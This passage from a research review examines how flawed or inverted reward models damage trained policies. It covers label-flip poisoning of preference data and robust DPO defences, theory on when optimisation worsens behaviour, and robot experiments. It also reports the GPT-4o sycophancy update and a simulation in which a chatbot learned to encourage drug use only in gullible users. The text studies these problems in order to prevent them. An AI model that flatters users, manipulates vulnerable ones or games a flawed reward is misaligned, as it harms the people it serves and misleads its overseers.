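If G is 40 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 200 flips. G is the sum of the forces from all the comparisons, so doubling the data without changing its mix roughly doubles the number of flips needed. In this setting, the attacker therefore has to corrupt a certain share of the data rather than a fixed number of comparisons.

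The attacker's task is harder if the flips push in different directions, because they then reinforce one another less. Let B be the largest effect of any single flip, and let μ measure how similar the directions of the two most similar flips are, from 0 to 1. No attack with K flips can reach the target exactly if

G > B × √(K + μK(K − 1)).

With 100 flips, the right-hand side is 10B when μ is 0 but 100B when μ is 1. A single pair of nearly identical comparisons brings μ close to 1, so this version may add little on real datasets. Another version of the theorem uses the combined effect of all the flips and is less sensitive to one duplicate.

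These guarantees are narrow, because a developer would have to check them separately for every policy an attacker might want, and ruling out one target does not rule out a less ambitious attack. An attack may also be impossible even if the condition fails. More importantly, the proofs assume fixed features, while neural reward models change their features during training. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* analyses the minimum cost of steering a reward model itself, and cites earlier experiments in which existing defences gave only limited protection.

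### Training that tolerates wrong labels

One defence is to limit the influence of any comparison that would do a lot of damage if its label were wrong. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes two ways to do this in the same fixed-feature setting. Trim-K discards the K comparisons with the largest potential effect, and Soft-Trim-K keeps them but gives them less weight. Neither method tries to identify the flipped labels. A flip's effect is the same size whichever answer the label favours, so a developer can calculate it from the corrupted data.

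They tested the methods on 160,000 Reddit comparisons with 30% of the labels (48,000) swapped, which they describe as a severe stress test. They measured the KL divergence between each resulting policy and one trained on clean labels, so lower is better. When the swaps affected the most influential comparisons, ordinary DPO had a divergence of 0.155, compared with 0.064 for Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 for Trim-K.

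Trimming helped much less when the attack aimed at a specific policy. In that test, all the methods included a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The divergence was 0.130 without trimming, 0.123 with Soft-Trim-K and 0.118 with Trim-K.

Trimming also discards good data. When the attack was smaller, this loss sometimes outweighed the benefit. The developer has to choose K without knowing how many labels are wrong, and the guarantee fails if K is too low.

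In ordinary DPO, K flips can shift the average gradient by at most the sum of the K largest individual effects, divided by the number of comparisons. The simplest bound in Trim-K's guarantee is this quantity plus additional terms, so it can't show that trimming is safer than not trimming. A sharper bound can be lower when the discarded comparisons resemble the rest of the data, but the experiments are better evidence that the method works.

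*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) presents FA-DPO, a method that estimates the probability that each label is wrong and allows that probability to depend on features such as length. This is closer to the problem of an inverted slice, where errors are more common on some inputs than others. As the share of swapped labels increased, FA-DPO stayed more accurate than earlier robust methods.

But a developer can't always tell from the labels alone which answer people preferred. If 42% of the labels on a topic favour A, the true figure might be 90% with 60% of the labels swapped, or 10% with 40% swapped, since the formula for p′ gives 42% in both cases. To tell them apart, the developer needs some reason to believe that most labels on the topic are correct, or a sample of labels from someone else.

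## When does optimising an inverted reward make behaviour worse?

Optimisation makes a policy worse on a prompt when the reward model tends to give higher scores to the worse of the policy's current answers. For gentle optimisation, the exact condition is a negative covariance between the learned reward and the true reward over those answers. Inverted slices often meet this condition, but pairwise accuracy below 50% doesn't guarantee it. A policy can also get worse on prompts where accuracy is well above 50%.

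### From the KL penalty to a covariance

Training with a KL penalty maximises E_π[r] − β × KL(π, π₀), where r is the learned reward, π₀ is the base policy and E_π means the average over answers drawn from π. On a single prompt, the optimum is the tilt:

π_β(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the base policy's answers.

Shapira and colleagues give a short proof. Taking logarithms of the tilt formula and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π_β(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this for r turns the objective into

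β ln Z − β × KL(π, π_β).

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π_β.

Now let g be anything one can measure about an answer, such as its true reward or whether it agrees with the user. Its average under the tilt is E₀[g × exp(r/β)] / Z, where E₀ is the average over the base policy's answers. Subtracting the original average, E₀[g], gives their Theorem 1:

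change in g = Cov₀(g, exp(r/β)) / Z.

This is exact for every β. When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β and Z is close to 1. The constant 1 has no covariance with anything, so

change in g ≈ Cov₀(g, r) / β.

Setting g to the true reward gives the central result. If the learned and true rewards have a negative covariance over the base policy's answers to a prompt, weak optimisation lowers the true reward on that prompt. Theorem 2 extends this to a set of prompts, where the average of the within-prompt covariances determines the direction, provided β is large enough. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the penalty weight, so their formulas look different.)

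Best-of-N has its own exact formula, Theorem 3. Let U(y) be the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than y. An answer wins if the other N − 1 draws all score no higher, which has probability U(y)^(N−1), and any of the N draws could be the winner. Therefore

change in g = N × Cov₀(g, U^(N−1)).

The proof assumes that two draws never tie for the highest score.

### A prompt with two answers

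Suppose the base policy gives a bad answer 30% of the time and a good one 70% of the time. The true reward is 1 for the good answer and 0 for the bad one, and the reward model reverses these scores. The covariance between the two rewards is then −0.3 × 0.7 = −0.21, so the weak-optimisation formula predicts that the bad answer's share will rise by 0.21/β.

| Optimisation | Bad answer's share | Weak-optimisation estimate |
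|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| β = 10 | 32% | 32% |
| β = 1 | 54% | 51% |
| β = 0.5 | 76% | 72% |
| β = 0.25 | 96% | 114% (impossible) |
| Best-of-4 | 76% | – |

The exact values come from the tilt. At β = 1, for example, the bad answer's weight is 0.3 × e ≈ 0.82 and the good answer's is 0.7, so the bad answer's share is 54%. Draws often tie here, so Theorem 3 doesn't apply directly. With best-of-4, the system returns the good answer only if all four draws are good, which happens 0.7⁴ ≈ 24% of the time.

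The damage also depends on how often the base policy already gives the bad answer. If that probability were 0.1% instead of 30%, optimisation would raise it to only about 5% at β = 0.25. When g is a yes-or-no property with base probability p, the exact formula contains the factor p(1 − p), so little changes if the policy nearly always does the same thing, unless the scores differ enormously.

An average over all prompts can hide the damage. Suppose 5% of prompts behave like the best-of-4 example, where good answers fall from 70% to 24%, while on the other 95% they rise from 70% to 90%. The overall share of good answers still rises from 70% to about 87%, compared with 90% if there were no inverted slice. With these numbers, the slice would have to cover about 30% of prompts before the overall share stopped rising.

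To test the predicted direction, Shapira and colleagues sorted questions containing a user's mistake by whether a reward model scored agreeing or correcting answers higher on average. They then applied best-of-N with the same reward model. As N grew, the chosen answers agreed with the mistake more often on questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less often on the rest. This is not very surprising, because picking the highest score tends to favour whichever kind of answer scores higher. The result is still informative because the researchers had measured the score gap on answers from a different language model, which they had instructed to agree or to correct, and the sign of that gap still predicted the direction of the change.

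### Low accuracy without harm

The covariance is closely related to pairwise accuracy. If y and y′ are two independent draws from the base policy,

Cov₀(g, r) = ½ × E[(g(y) − g(y′)) × (r(y) − r(y′))].

When g is the true reward, correctly ranked pairs add to the covariance and misranked pairs subtract from it. Unlike pairwise accuracy, the covariance weights each pair by the differences in true reward and in the reward model's score, and by how often the policy would produce that pair.

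These weights can easily change whether a reward model counts as inverted. Suppose a prompt has ten possible answers with true rewards from 1 to 10. The reward model scores the best two correctly, at 10 and 9, but reverses the scores of the other eight, so the answer worth 8 gets 1 and the answer worth 1 gets 8. It ranks only 17 of the 45 pairs correctly, or 38%. If the base policy gives each of the top two answers 49% of the time and each of the others 0.25%, the covariance is positive, at 0.63, and weak optimisation improves the policy. A test set that sampled the ten answers equally would show an inversion that would have little effect on this policy in training.

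Shang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by studying the path of training instead of its end point. They analyse policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, for a single prompt with exact gradients and no KL penalty. In the simplest version, each answer has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The logit of answer y changes at the rate

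π(y) × (r(y) − the policy's current average reward).

An answer therefore pushes its own logit up only while it scores above the average, and it moves slowly if it is rare. This makes two kinds of reward error benign:

- **The wrong score is below the policy's initial average.** If the average is 0.5 and the reward model scores two poor answers 0.1 and 0.2 in the wrong order, both will generally lose probability anyway. The exception is when the answer with the undeserved low score is the best one.
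- **The wrongly scored answer is very unlikely under the initial policy.** Shang and colleagues prove that training on the learned reward and on the true reward then produces nearly the same policy. How unlikely the answer must be depends on the length of training, and the threshold in their proof shrinks exponentially as training goes on.

The second result doesn't contradict the tilt. Under the tilt, even a very rare answer can become dominant if its score is high enough and β is small enough, but training that stops early may never reach that point.

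Some reward errors even help training. Shang and colleagues simulated a prompt with one excellent answer (true reward 1), one mediocre answer (0.8) and many bad ones (−1). When the policy started out much more likely to give the mediocre answer than the excellent one, training on the true reward first concentrated almost all probability on the mediocre answer and then stalled. When they wrongly scored the mediocre answer −1, the policy moved straight to the excellent one. They prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the excellent answer is rare enough at the start. However, the relative advantage their proof guarantees grows slowly, only about tripling when the excellent answer is made a million times rarer.

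The same researchers found a related effect in ordinary training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two formatting constraints and gave half credit for meeting only one. When the model was initially much more likely to meet one constraint than the other, half credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, whereas rewarding only full success could teach it both. When the two were about equally likely, both schemes tended to work. Half credit had the opposite effect in some other cases, so this result is not a general argument against it.

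Errors of this kind can be harmful even when no answer outscores the best one. If the reward model gives a common bad answer a middling score, the policy can still get stuck giving that answer.

### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues used these findings to design a measure called harm-aware accuracy, which counts a pair as correct if

r(rejected) < max(r(chosen), average score of the policy's own answers).

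A misranking therefore carries no penalty when the worse answer scores below the policy's average, since the policy is then unlikely to start producing it more often. A second version also gives more weight to pairs that the policy is likely to produce.

The measures were compared by training four language models, with between 1 and 3 billion parameters, against 13 reward models each. Another reward model supplied the "true" rewards. Harm-aware accuracy was usually better than ordinary accuracy at predicting which reward models would produce the largest gains. But its correlation with the gains stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, and weighting by probability did not consistently help. All the measures predicted results much better on prompts from the policy's training set than on RewardBench 2.

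Harm-aware accuracy can mislead as a test of whether a slice is inverted. It is never lower than ordinary accuracy, and a reward model that guesses gets 62.5% rather than 50% if half of all scores lie below the average. The measure can also hide a harmful error. If a reward model gives the best answer the lowest score of all and a bad answer a score just below the policy's average, the pair counts as correct, but training would still push the policy away from its best answer.

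### Harm without an inversion

A bad behaviour can become more common even if the reward model correctly scores it below success. Luo and colleagues derive from the tilt that, under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more frequent when its average score exceeds the average score of the outcomes it competes with.

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to delete one file. The agent deletes the right file 20% of the time, deletes the wrong file 10% of the time, and does nothing 70% of the time. The reward model scores these outcomes 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1, so the average score is 0.27. Success scores highest, but deleting the wrong file also scores well above the average.

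| Outcome | Base policy | β = 0.25 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right file deleted | 20% | 61% | 94% |
| Wrong file deleted | 10% | 20% | 6% |
| Nothing deleted | 70% | 19% | about 0% |

At β = 0.25 success has tripled, but wrong deletions have doubled. Whether the policy is worse overall depends on how bad a wrong deletion is. If success is worth 1, doing nothing 0 and deleting the wrong file −5, the average true reward falls from −0.30 to −0.41. The reward model wrongly ranks wrong deletions above doing nothing, but it correctly ranks 70% of pairs of different outcomes drawn from the base policy, so the slice is not inverted by pairwise accuracy. The covariance is negative because it also depends on how bad the misranked outcome is.

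Luo and colleagues use this rule to predict, before training, which robot failures a reward model will amplify.

### Why the strength of optimisation matters

A stronger KL penalty limits the damage, but under weak optimisation, behaviour on an inverted slice still gets worse. Doubling the penalty coefficient β roughly halves both the loss on that slice and the gain everywhere else, so raising β leaves the balance between them about the same.

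Strong optimisation can change the direction of the effect. Lowering β a little further changes g in proportion to the covariance under the current policy, which has already shifted toward high-scoring answers. The change in g therefore depends increasingly on which answers score highest. Shapira and colleagues show that a few rare answers with extreme scores can reverse the effect.

Their construction works in either direction. As an example of the harmful direction, suppose good answers make up 70% of the base policy's output and all score 1. Of the bad answers, 99% score 0 and 1% score 3.

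| Optimisation | Share of good answers |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| β = 1 | 84% |
| β = 0.5 | 77% |
| β = 0.25 | 7% |
| Best-of-4 | 98% |
| Best-of-1,000 | 5% |

The reward model ranks the good answer higher in 99% of pairs that contain one good and one bad answer. Weak optimisation helps, as the positive covariance predicts, but strong optimisation ruins the policy. Best-of-4 sampling is nearly safe because four samples rarely include a bad answer that the reward model overrates, whereas a thousand samples usually do.

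Shapira and colleagues use the reverse example, in which every agreeing answer scores 1, while most corrections score 0 and a few score very high. Weak optimisation then increases agreement, but strong optimisation reduces it. Behaviour that gets worse on a slice under weak optimisation may therefore recover under stronger optimisation. Relying on this would be dangerous, because it requires the highest-scoring answers on the slice to be good.

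For best-of-N, pairwise accuracy and the highest scores matter at different values of N. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study questions with answers that are either correct or incorrect. Best-of-two improves on a single draw exactly when the reward model's accuracy is above 50% on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer from the policy. If p is the policy's original share of correct answers and a is that accuracy, the change is

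p(1 − p)(2a − 1).

An inversion on the policy's own answers is therefore both necessary and sufficient for harm under best-of-two.

For large N, the outcome depends on whether correct or incorrect answers reach the highest scores. Combining the two conditions gives four patterns:

| Accuracy on the policy's own pairs | Highest scores go to | As N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | Correct answers | Typically improves throughout |
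| Above 50% | Incorrect answers | Typically improves, then gets worse |
| Below 50% | Correct answers | Typically gets worse, then improves |
| Below 50% | Incorrect answers | Typically gets worse throughout |

If both groups' scores follow bell curves, the group with the wider spread eventually wins, whatever its average. Yano and colleagues estimate that the highest incorrect score catches up with the highest correct one at about

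N = exp(d² / 2s²),

where d is the correct answers' lead in average score and s is how much larger the incorrect answers' standard deviation is. With d = 1 and s = 0.5, this happens at an N of about 7, but with s = 0.3 it takes about 260. The formula is only a rough guide to when sampling more answers stops helping, but it shows how little a test at one value of N can say about another.

A KL penalty also doesn't protect against some extreme errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) treats the learned reward as the true reward plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, with extreme values relatively common, a policy can score arbitrarily high on the penalised objective while its true reward barely changes. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, the optimal policy under the penalty does improve the true reward. Simulations in *Whether or Where?* (2026) show a similar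 contrast for best-of-N. With normally distributed errors, results never declined as N rose to 512. With the heaviest-tailed errors, results rose and then fell at every level of correlation tested.

The theory's reassuring result doesn't apply to an inverted subdomain, because it assumes that the error is independent of the true reward. If the learned reward is exactly the negative of the true one, the error is −2 times the true reward, so the reward model underrates the best answers most. Training can therefore make behaviour worse even when no score is extreme.

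These examples also explain why low prediction error need not mean low regret, the point for which Luo and colleagues cite *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025). Regret is how far the trained policy falls short of the best achievable true reward. If good answers are worth 1 and bad ones 0, the learned reward in the example with rare overrated answers is exactly right for 99.7% of the base policy's output, and its mean squared error is 0.027. Yet at β = 0.25 the trained policy gives good answers only 7% of the time, because prediction error is averaged over the answers the policy gives before training, and optimisation changes which answers it gives.

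### When prompts share one policy

The tilt formula treats each prompt separately, but a real language model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Its behaviour on a slice therefore also depends on what it learns from prompts outside that slice.

A more general formula still holds. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, define ω(y) as an answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. For any property g of the answers themselves,

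change in g = Cov(ω, g).

This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a trait's average. It holds however the parameters are shared, as long as the update adds no answers that the policy couldn't give before. Under the tilt, ω is exp(r/β)/Z, which gives Theorem 1 again. With shared parameters, the rewards on a prompt no longer determine ω there, so the sign of the within-prompt covariance doesn't determine which way the policy will move.

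In their experiment, they trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding only correct answers. Each prompt included a hint about the answer, and the share of correct hints ranged from 10% to 90% across runs. When at least half the hints were correct, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint on a separate set of questions. Following a hint that is right half the time beats guessing among four options. The reward was correct on every training prompt, including those with wrong hints, so the model became worse on that subset without any inversion in the reward. The model was very small, and larger ones that can do the arithmetic may have less reason to rely on hints.

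What the policy learns from other prompts could either protect an inverted slice or make it worse, depending on the cause of the inversion. If someone has swapped the labels on a single topic and the policy can't easily treat that topic differently, what it learns about accuracy elsewhere may outweigh the bad signal. But if the slice is inverted because the reward model favours long answers everywhere, including on a topic where people want short ones, the other prompts also push the policy toward length. It may then become wordy on the slice faster than the slice's own rewards would make it. Shang and colleagues leave how reward errors interact across prompts to future work.

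## What has happened when policies were trained on such rewards?

In the most direct experiment so far, Luo and colleagues trained a robot against a learned reward. The robot became better at opening the right drawer, but its chance of opening the wrong one rose by about the same amount, even though the reward model did not rank wrong-drawer attempts above successes. The evidence for language models is less direct and consists mainly of best-of-N experiments, a failed ChatGPT update and a simulation with invented users.

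### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

In the simulated task, the upper drawer of a cabinet starts partly open and the instruction is to open the middle one. Success requires opening the middle drawer at least 54 millimetres. An attempt that falls short of this is a wrong-object failure if the upper drawer opens more than 20 millimetres further.

The main reward came from Robometer, a 4-billion-parameter model that estimates from eight video frames the probability that the robot has done its task. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026, *Robometer*) trained it on more than a million recordings. They knew about the wrong-object problem and included pairs of recordings from different tasks, training the model to give zero progress to the one that didn't match the instruction. Another reward model, RoboReward, often gave its maximum score to a real robot that had picked up the wrong object. Training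 with RoboReward raised success on that task from 20% to 55%, while training with Robometer raised it to 85%.

Luo and colleagues started with a policy trained to imitate demonstrations, which succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. From this starting policy, they did ten separate PPO runs, five using Robometer's score as the reward and five using ground truth, measured by how far the middle drawer had opened. Each run used 5,040 attempts, and every trained policy was tested on the same 512 seeds. They also did three runs with a larger version of RoboReward and three with the training recipe that Robometer's developers recommend.

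| Reward | Runs | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's recommended recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |

The changes are in percentage points, with margins of error of three to five points. Every Robometer run raised wrong-object failures by at least 9 points, and no ground-truth run raised them by more than about 4. Three more runs with each reward on a second machine gave similar results. Over all eight runs per reward, the gap between the two rewards was 8.3 points. If the choice of reward made no difference, randomly reshuffling the runs between the two rewards would produce a gap this large only about twice in 10,000 tries.

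The policies trained on Robometer and on ground truth ended up about equally far from the starting policy in KL divergence, so Robometer's result wasn't just due to more optimisation. The result also held when the threshold for a wrong-object failure was set anywhere from 5 to 40 millimetres of extra opening. The count of wrong-object failures understates the change because it leaves out attempts that opened both drawers. The share of all attempts that pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further open rose by 15.7 percentage points with Robometer and 5.0 with ground truth.

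The success rate rose from about 17% to 27%, but the policy also opened the wrong drawer more often, which a developer who watched only the success rate would have missed. If opening the wrong drawer does about as much harm as a success does good, the two changes roughly cancel out.

### Why success and failure rose together

Robometer was not inverted on the starting policy's attempts. Its AUROC was 0.850 for successes against all failures and 0.539 (95% interval roughly 0.45 to 0.63) for successes against wrong-object failures. It could barely tell wrong-object failures from successes, and did not clearly score either higher. The overall AUROC was high because 83% of the failures were of other kinds, and most of those scored low.

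Successes scored 0.64 on average and wrong-object failures 0.61, while the published averages imply about 0.18 for the remaining failures. The average over all attempts was 0.32. Under the tilt, an outcome becomes more common when it scores higher than the alternatives, so training turned low-scoring attempts into both successes and wrong-object failures.

Robometer's scores depended on the kind of task but hardly on which drawer the instruction named. Luo and colleagues rescored 3,584 stored attempts after changing only the instruction. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, the average scores fell below 0.02. When it was to open the top drawer, attempts that had pulled the top drawer averaged 0.60, lower than the 0.75 average for attempts that had opened the middle one. Measured against that instruction, the AUROC would be about 0.30, which is an inversion, although some of the top-drawer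 attempts opened the drawer only a little further.

The mismatched pairs in Robometer's training probably made it better at distinguishing different tasks than at distinguishing two drawers in one cabinet. The researchers recommend adding training examples in which the robot performs the same action on a different object in the scene.

A second drawer study did involve an inversion. It used a different cabinet layout and a policy whose earlier training had included rewards from both Robometer and RoboReward. The AUROCs of 0.813 and 0.372 mentioned earlier come from this study and cover attempts from before, during and after training. The inversion was already present in the initial policy's attempts, for which the AUROC was 0.365.

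The damage was nevertheless smaller. Training on Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8, while training on ground truth raised success by 13.3 points and reduced wrong-object failures by 1.6. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the inversion, but an AUROC below 0.5 didn't guarantee greater harm.

When the same test seeds were compared before and after training, most of the new wrong-object failures had previously been failures of other kinds. Over five runs, 189 failures of other kinds became wrong-object failures, while only 45 successes did. Another 302 failures of other kinds became successes, as did 50 wrong-object failures.

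Success fell when the inversion was severe and training could quickly concentrate on the highest-scoring behaviour. In one set-up, training could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of the random noise from which the policy generates its movements. Robometer's AUROC for distinguishing successes from wrong-object failures in those attempts was 0.195. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. Successes also fell and wrong-object failures also rose in the other four runs, although the drop in success was within the margin of error in two.

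Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of the restricted set-up's 29 results across the study's two tasks. They did not clearly increase in any of the six drawer runs that used LIV, a 2023 model that compares the final image with the instruction.

### The same policies on a physical robot

Luo and colleagues also ran policies from the first drawer study, without further training, on a real robot arm with a cabinet that matched the simulated one. Each row in the table covers 120 trials.

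| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on ground truth | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |

The gap in wrong-object failures between the two trained groups was 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. A smaller test with policies from the second drawer study found a difference in the same direction, but 40 trials per policy were too few to be conclusive.

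All the training took place in simulation, so these trials show that the bad behavior carries over to a real robot, but they don't show that training on a real robot would produce it. Robometer's scores on the real videos suggest that it would. Before training, wrong-object failures in those videos scored 0.59 on average, compared with 0.10 for all trials.

### Predicting the harm before training

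The explanation uses only the starting policy's attempts and their scores, so it can yield predictions before training. Luo and colleagues tested this on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block and ignore a second cube, the decoy. The starting policy chose between the cubes mostly by their position. When it stacked the decoy, it therefore did so instead of stacking the red cube, and the relevant comparison was between the scores for those two outcomes.

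| Red cube's position | Decoy's colour | Average score when decoy stacked | Average score when red cube stacked | Decoy stacked, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20% → 69% |
| Second | Near-red | 0.52 | 0.73 | 18% → 0% |
| First | Near-red or blue | 0.45 | 0.67 | 18% → 0% |

As predicted, only the arrangement in the top row went wrong. In the other two arrangements, success rose to 88% and 84%. Training on ground truth eliminated decoy stacks in all three.

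In the top row, the average scores are inverted, and the result was far worse than on the drawer task. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second position, whichever cube was there. With a near-red decoy, position had a larger effect on the score than which cube was stacked.

The bottom row shows that training on other inputs can keep a policy from learning the wrong behaviour on an inverted slice. Half of those attempts had the same near-red decoy in the same position as in the top row, but the policy made one choice of position for both colours. Because stacking a blue decoy scored only 0.17, the blue cases shifted the policy toward the red cube's position, and it stopped stacking near-red decoys as well. Applying the rule to each colour separately would have predicted that the policy stacks near-red decoys.

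From these results, the researchers derived a check to run before training:

1. Run the starting policy once on the test seeds.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the proposed reward.
4. Flag the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they would replace. On the drawer task these are all attempts, and on the stacking task they are the correct stacks.

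The check correctly predicted the outcome in all nine studies that trained the full policy. It flagged the reward in five, and in each of those, training on the learned reward produced more wrong-object failures than training on ground truth. In the four studies where it raised no flag, the learned reward produced no more of these failures than ground truth did. Seven of the nine predictions were made before training. The check needed 120 to 512 labelled attempts, about a tenth or less of the attempts in a training run.

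This is a good record, but the nine studies are not independent. They cover two tasks, come from the same researchers, and mostly use some version of Robometer. The check also requires someone to think of the failure in advance and judge what it would replace, which the stacking task shows can be difficult.

The tilt predicts the direction of a change in success much better than its size. For one reward that combined Robometer with a classifier trained on simulator labels, the tilt predicted a 28-point rise, but the measured rise was 15.5 points.

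The check measures something different from a test for inversion, and there is some evidence that it is a better predictor of which failures will increase. Across the five restricted drawer runs with Robometer, the increase in wrong-object failures had a correlation of 0.80 with the gap between the wrong-object average and the overall average, but only 0.10 with the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures. Five runs are very few for estimating either correlation.

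### A reward that ignores the wrong object

Luo and colleagues removed the effect by changing the video frames that Robometer scored. After each attempt, they copied the simulator's state, put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its starting position, and rendered the frames again. In the new frames, an attempt that had opened only the upper drawer looked like one that had opened nothing.

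On the drawer task, this lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Successes still averaged 0.61. Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, almost exactly the same changes as training on ground truth. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, the robot stopped stacking the decoy, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, wrong-object failures occurred in 10.8% of trials, close to the 10.0% for policies trained on ground truth.

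Rendering the frames again without resetting the objects did not help. On the stacking task, three runs of this control ended with 47, 88 and 91 decoy stacks in 128 attempts, and two of them ended with a single success. Giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than a millimetre also failed on the drawer task. The robot had nudged another drawer in almost every success, so the rule withheld reward from successes too, and they fell from 88 to 25 out of 512.

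The method needs a simulator and a list of objects that shouldn't move. It also doesn't help when a robot picks the right object but handles it badly, such as by spilling what it pours.

### Language models that agree with false beliefs

The closest parallel in text is the best-of-N experiment by Shapira and colleagues described earlier, in which the gap in average score between agreeing and correcting answers predicted the direction of drift. The gap favoured agreement on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer than when they hesitantly suggested a wrong one. The three reward models ranged from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones did no better. All three are small, so the result may not apply to the reward models that large developers use.

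The 30% to 40% figure is only approximate. The two kinds of answer may have differed in style, and some prompts contained no false belief to correct. One of these asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue.

The researchers compared an existing language model before and after PPO and found that it agreed with users' mistakes more often afterwards. This is consistent with the theory but a weak test of it, because they did not train the policy on the rewards they had measured. The rise in the overall rate also doesn't show that the increase came from the prompts where the gap favoured agreement.

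### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the model's use of memory and more recent data.

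Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launch, offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, showed nothing alarming. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares the results, the small number who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but others were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the launch process had no evaluation for it. OpenAI launched the model based on the user results and later said this was the wrong decision.

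The A/B test was a weak safeguard against this problem. OpenAI says such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users tend to reward agreement, a test based on their ratings has the same flaw as a reward based on them, and a more sycophantic model will look like an improvement.

This episode is a good example of a flawed reward causing harm that ordinary tests missed, but OpenAI hasn't shown that the reward was inverted in any subdomain. Neither account reports how the new signal or the combined reward ranked answers that agreed with the user against more honest ones.

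A combined reward can become inverted when the weights on its component signals change, even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose that on some topic the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the users' signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the users' signal has 20%, the honest answer's combined score is 0.4 points higher. If the weights are 60% and 40%, the flattering answer's score is 0.2 points higher. OpenAI's explanation is consistent with a shift of this kind, but also with a smaller one that made sycophancy more common without reversing the ranking.

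Whether the reward was right also depends on whose judgment counts. The users in the A/B test apparently preferred the new model, so the reward may have been right by their standard, but sycophancy is a fault under OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

Later work makes an inversion by that second standard more plausible. Sodhi and colleagues found that a reward model trained on ordinary users' choices favoured accepting the user's premise, and they warn that optimising such preferences could produce behaviour like GPT-4o's. They do not say that this reward model was used in training GPT-4o.

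The change in GPT-4o was also broad enough for OpenAI to recognise the problem within days. If it had affected only a few percent of conversations, OpenAI might have taken much longer to notice.

### Harm limited to a few users

A simulation shows that the harm can be narrow. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most users gave realistic feedback, but a few, whom the prompts described as gullible or overdependent, gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behavior.

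A chatbot trained on such rewards learned to encourage harmful behaviour in vulnerable users, even when they were only 2% of users, and it behaved well with everyone else. This happened even when the model was not told that these users were gullible. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were the same as before training.

This case is closer to an inverted slice than the GPT-4o episode, because the group is easy to describe and its ratings were designed to favour the worse answer. But the reward came directly from simulated users, not from a reward model trained on human comparisons. Williams and colleagues ran no experiments with real users, so their study shows that training can produce such targeted behaviour but doesn't measure how often real feedback would lead to it.

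The rest of the data protected the slice for the robot with two decoy colours, but it did not do so here. A likely reason is that the language model could recognise the vulnerable users and respond to them differently, whereas the robot made one choice for both decoys. If so, more capable policies may get less protection from what they learn outside the slice.

### Should the robot result carry over to text?

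Few studies train a policy and then measure its behaviour on the inputs where the reward was wrong. Most work on inverted rewards examines only the reward model. Puri and Prakash, for example, inverted reward models on many kinds of advice but trained no policy with them. Studies that do train policies usually report only averages over whole test suites.

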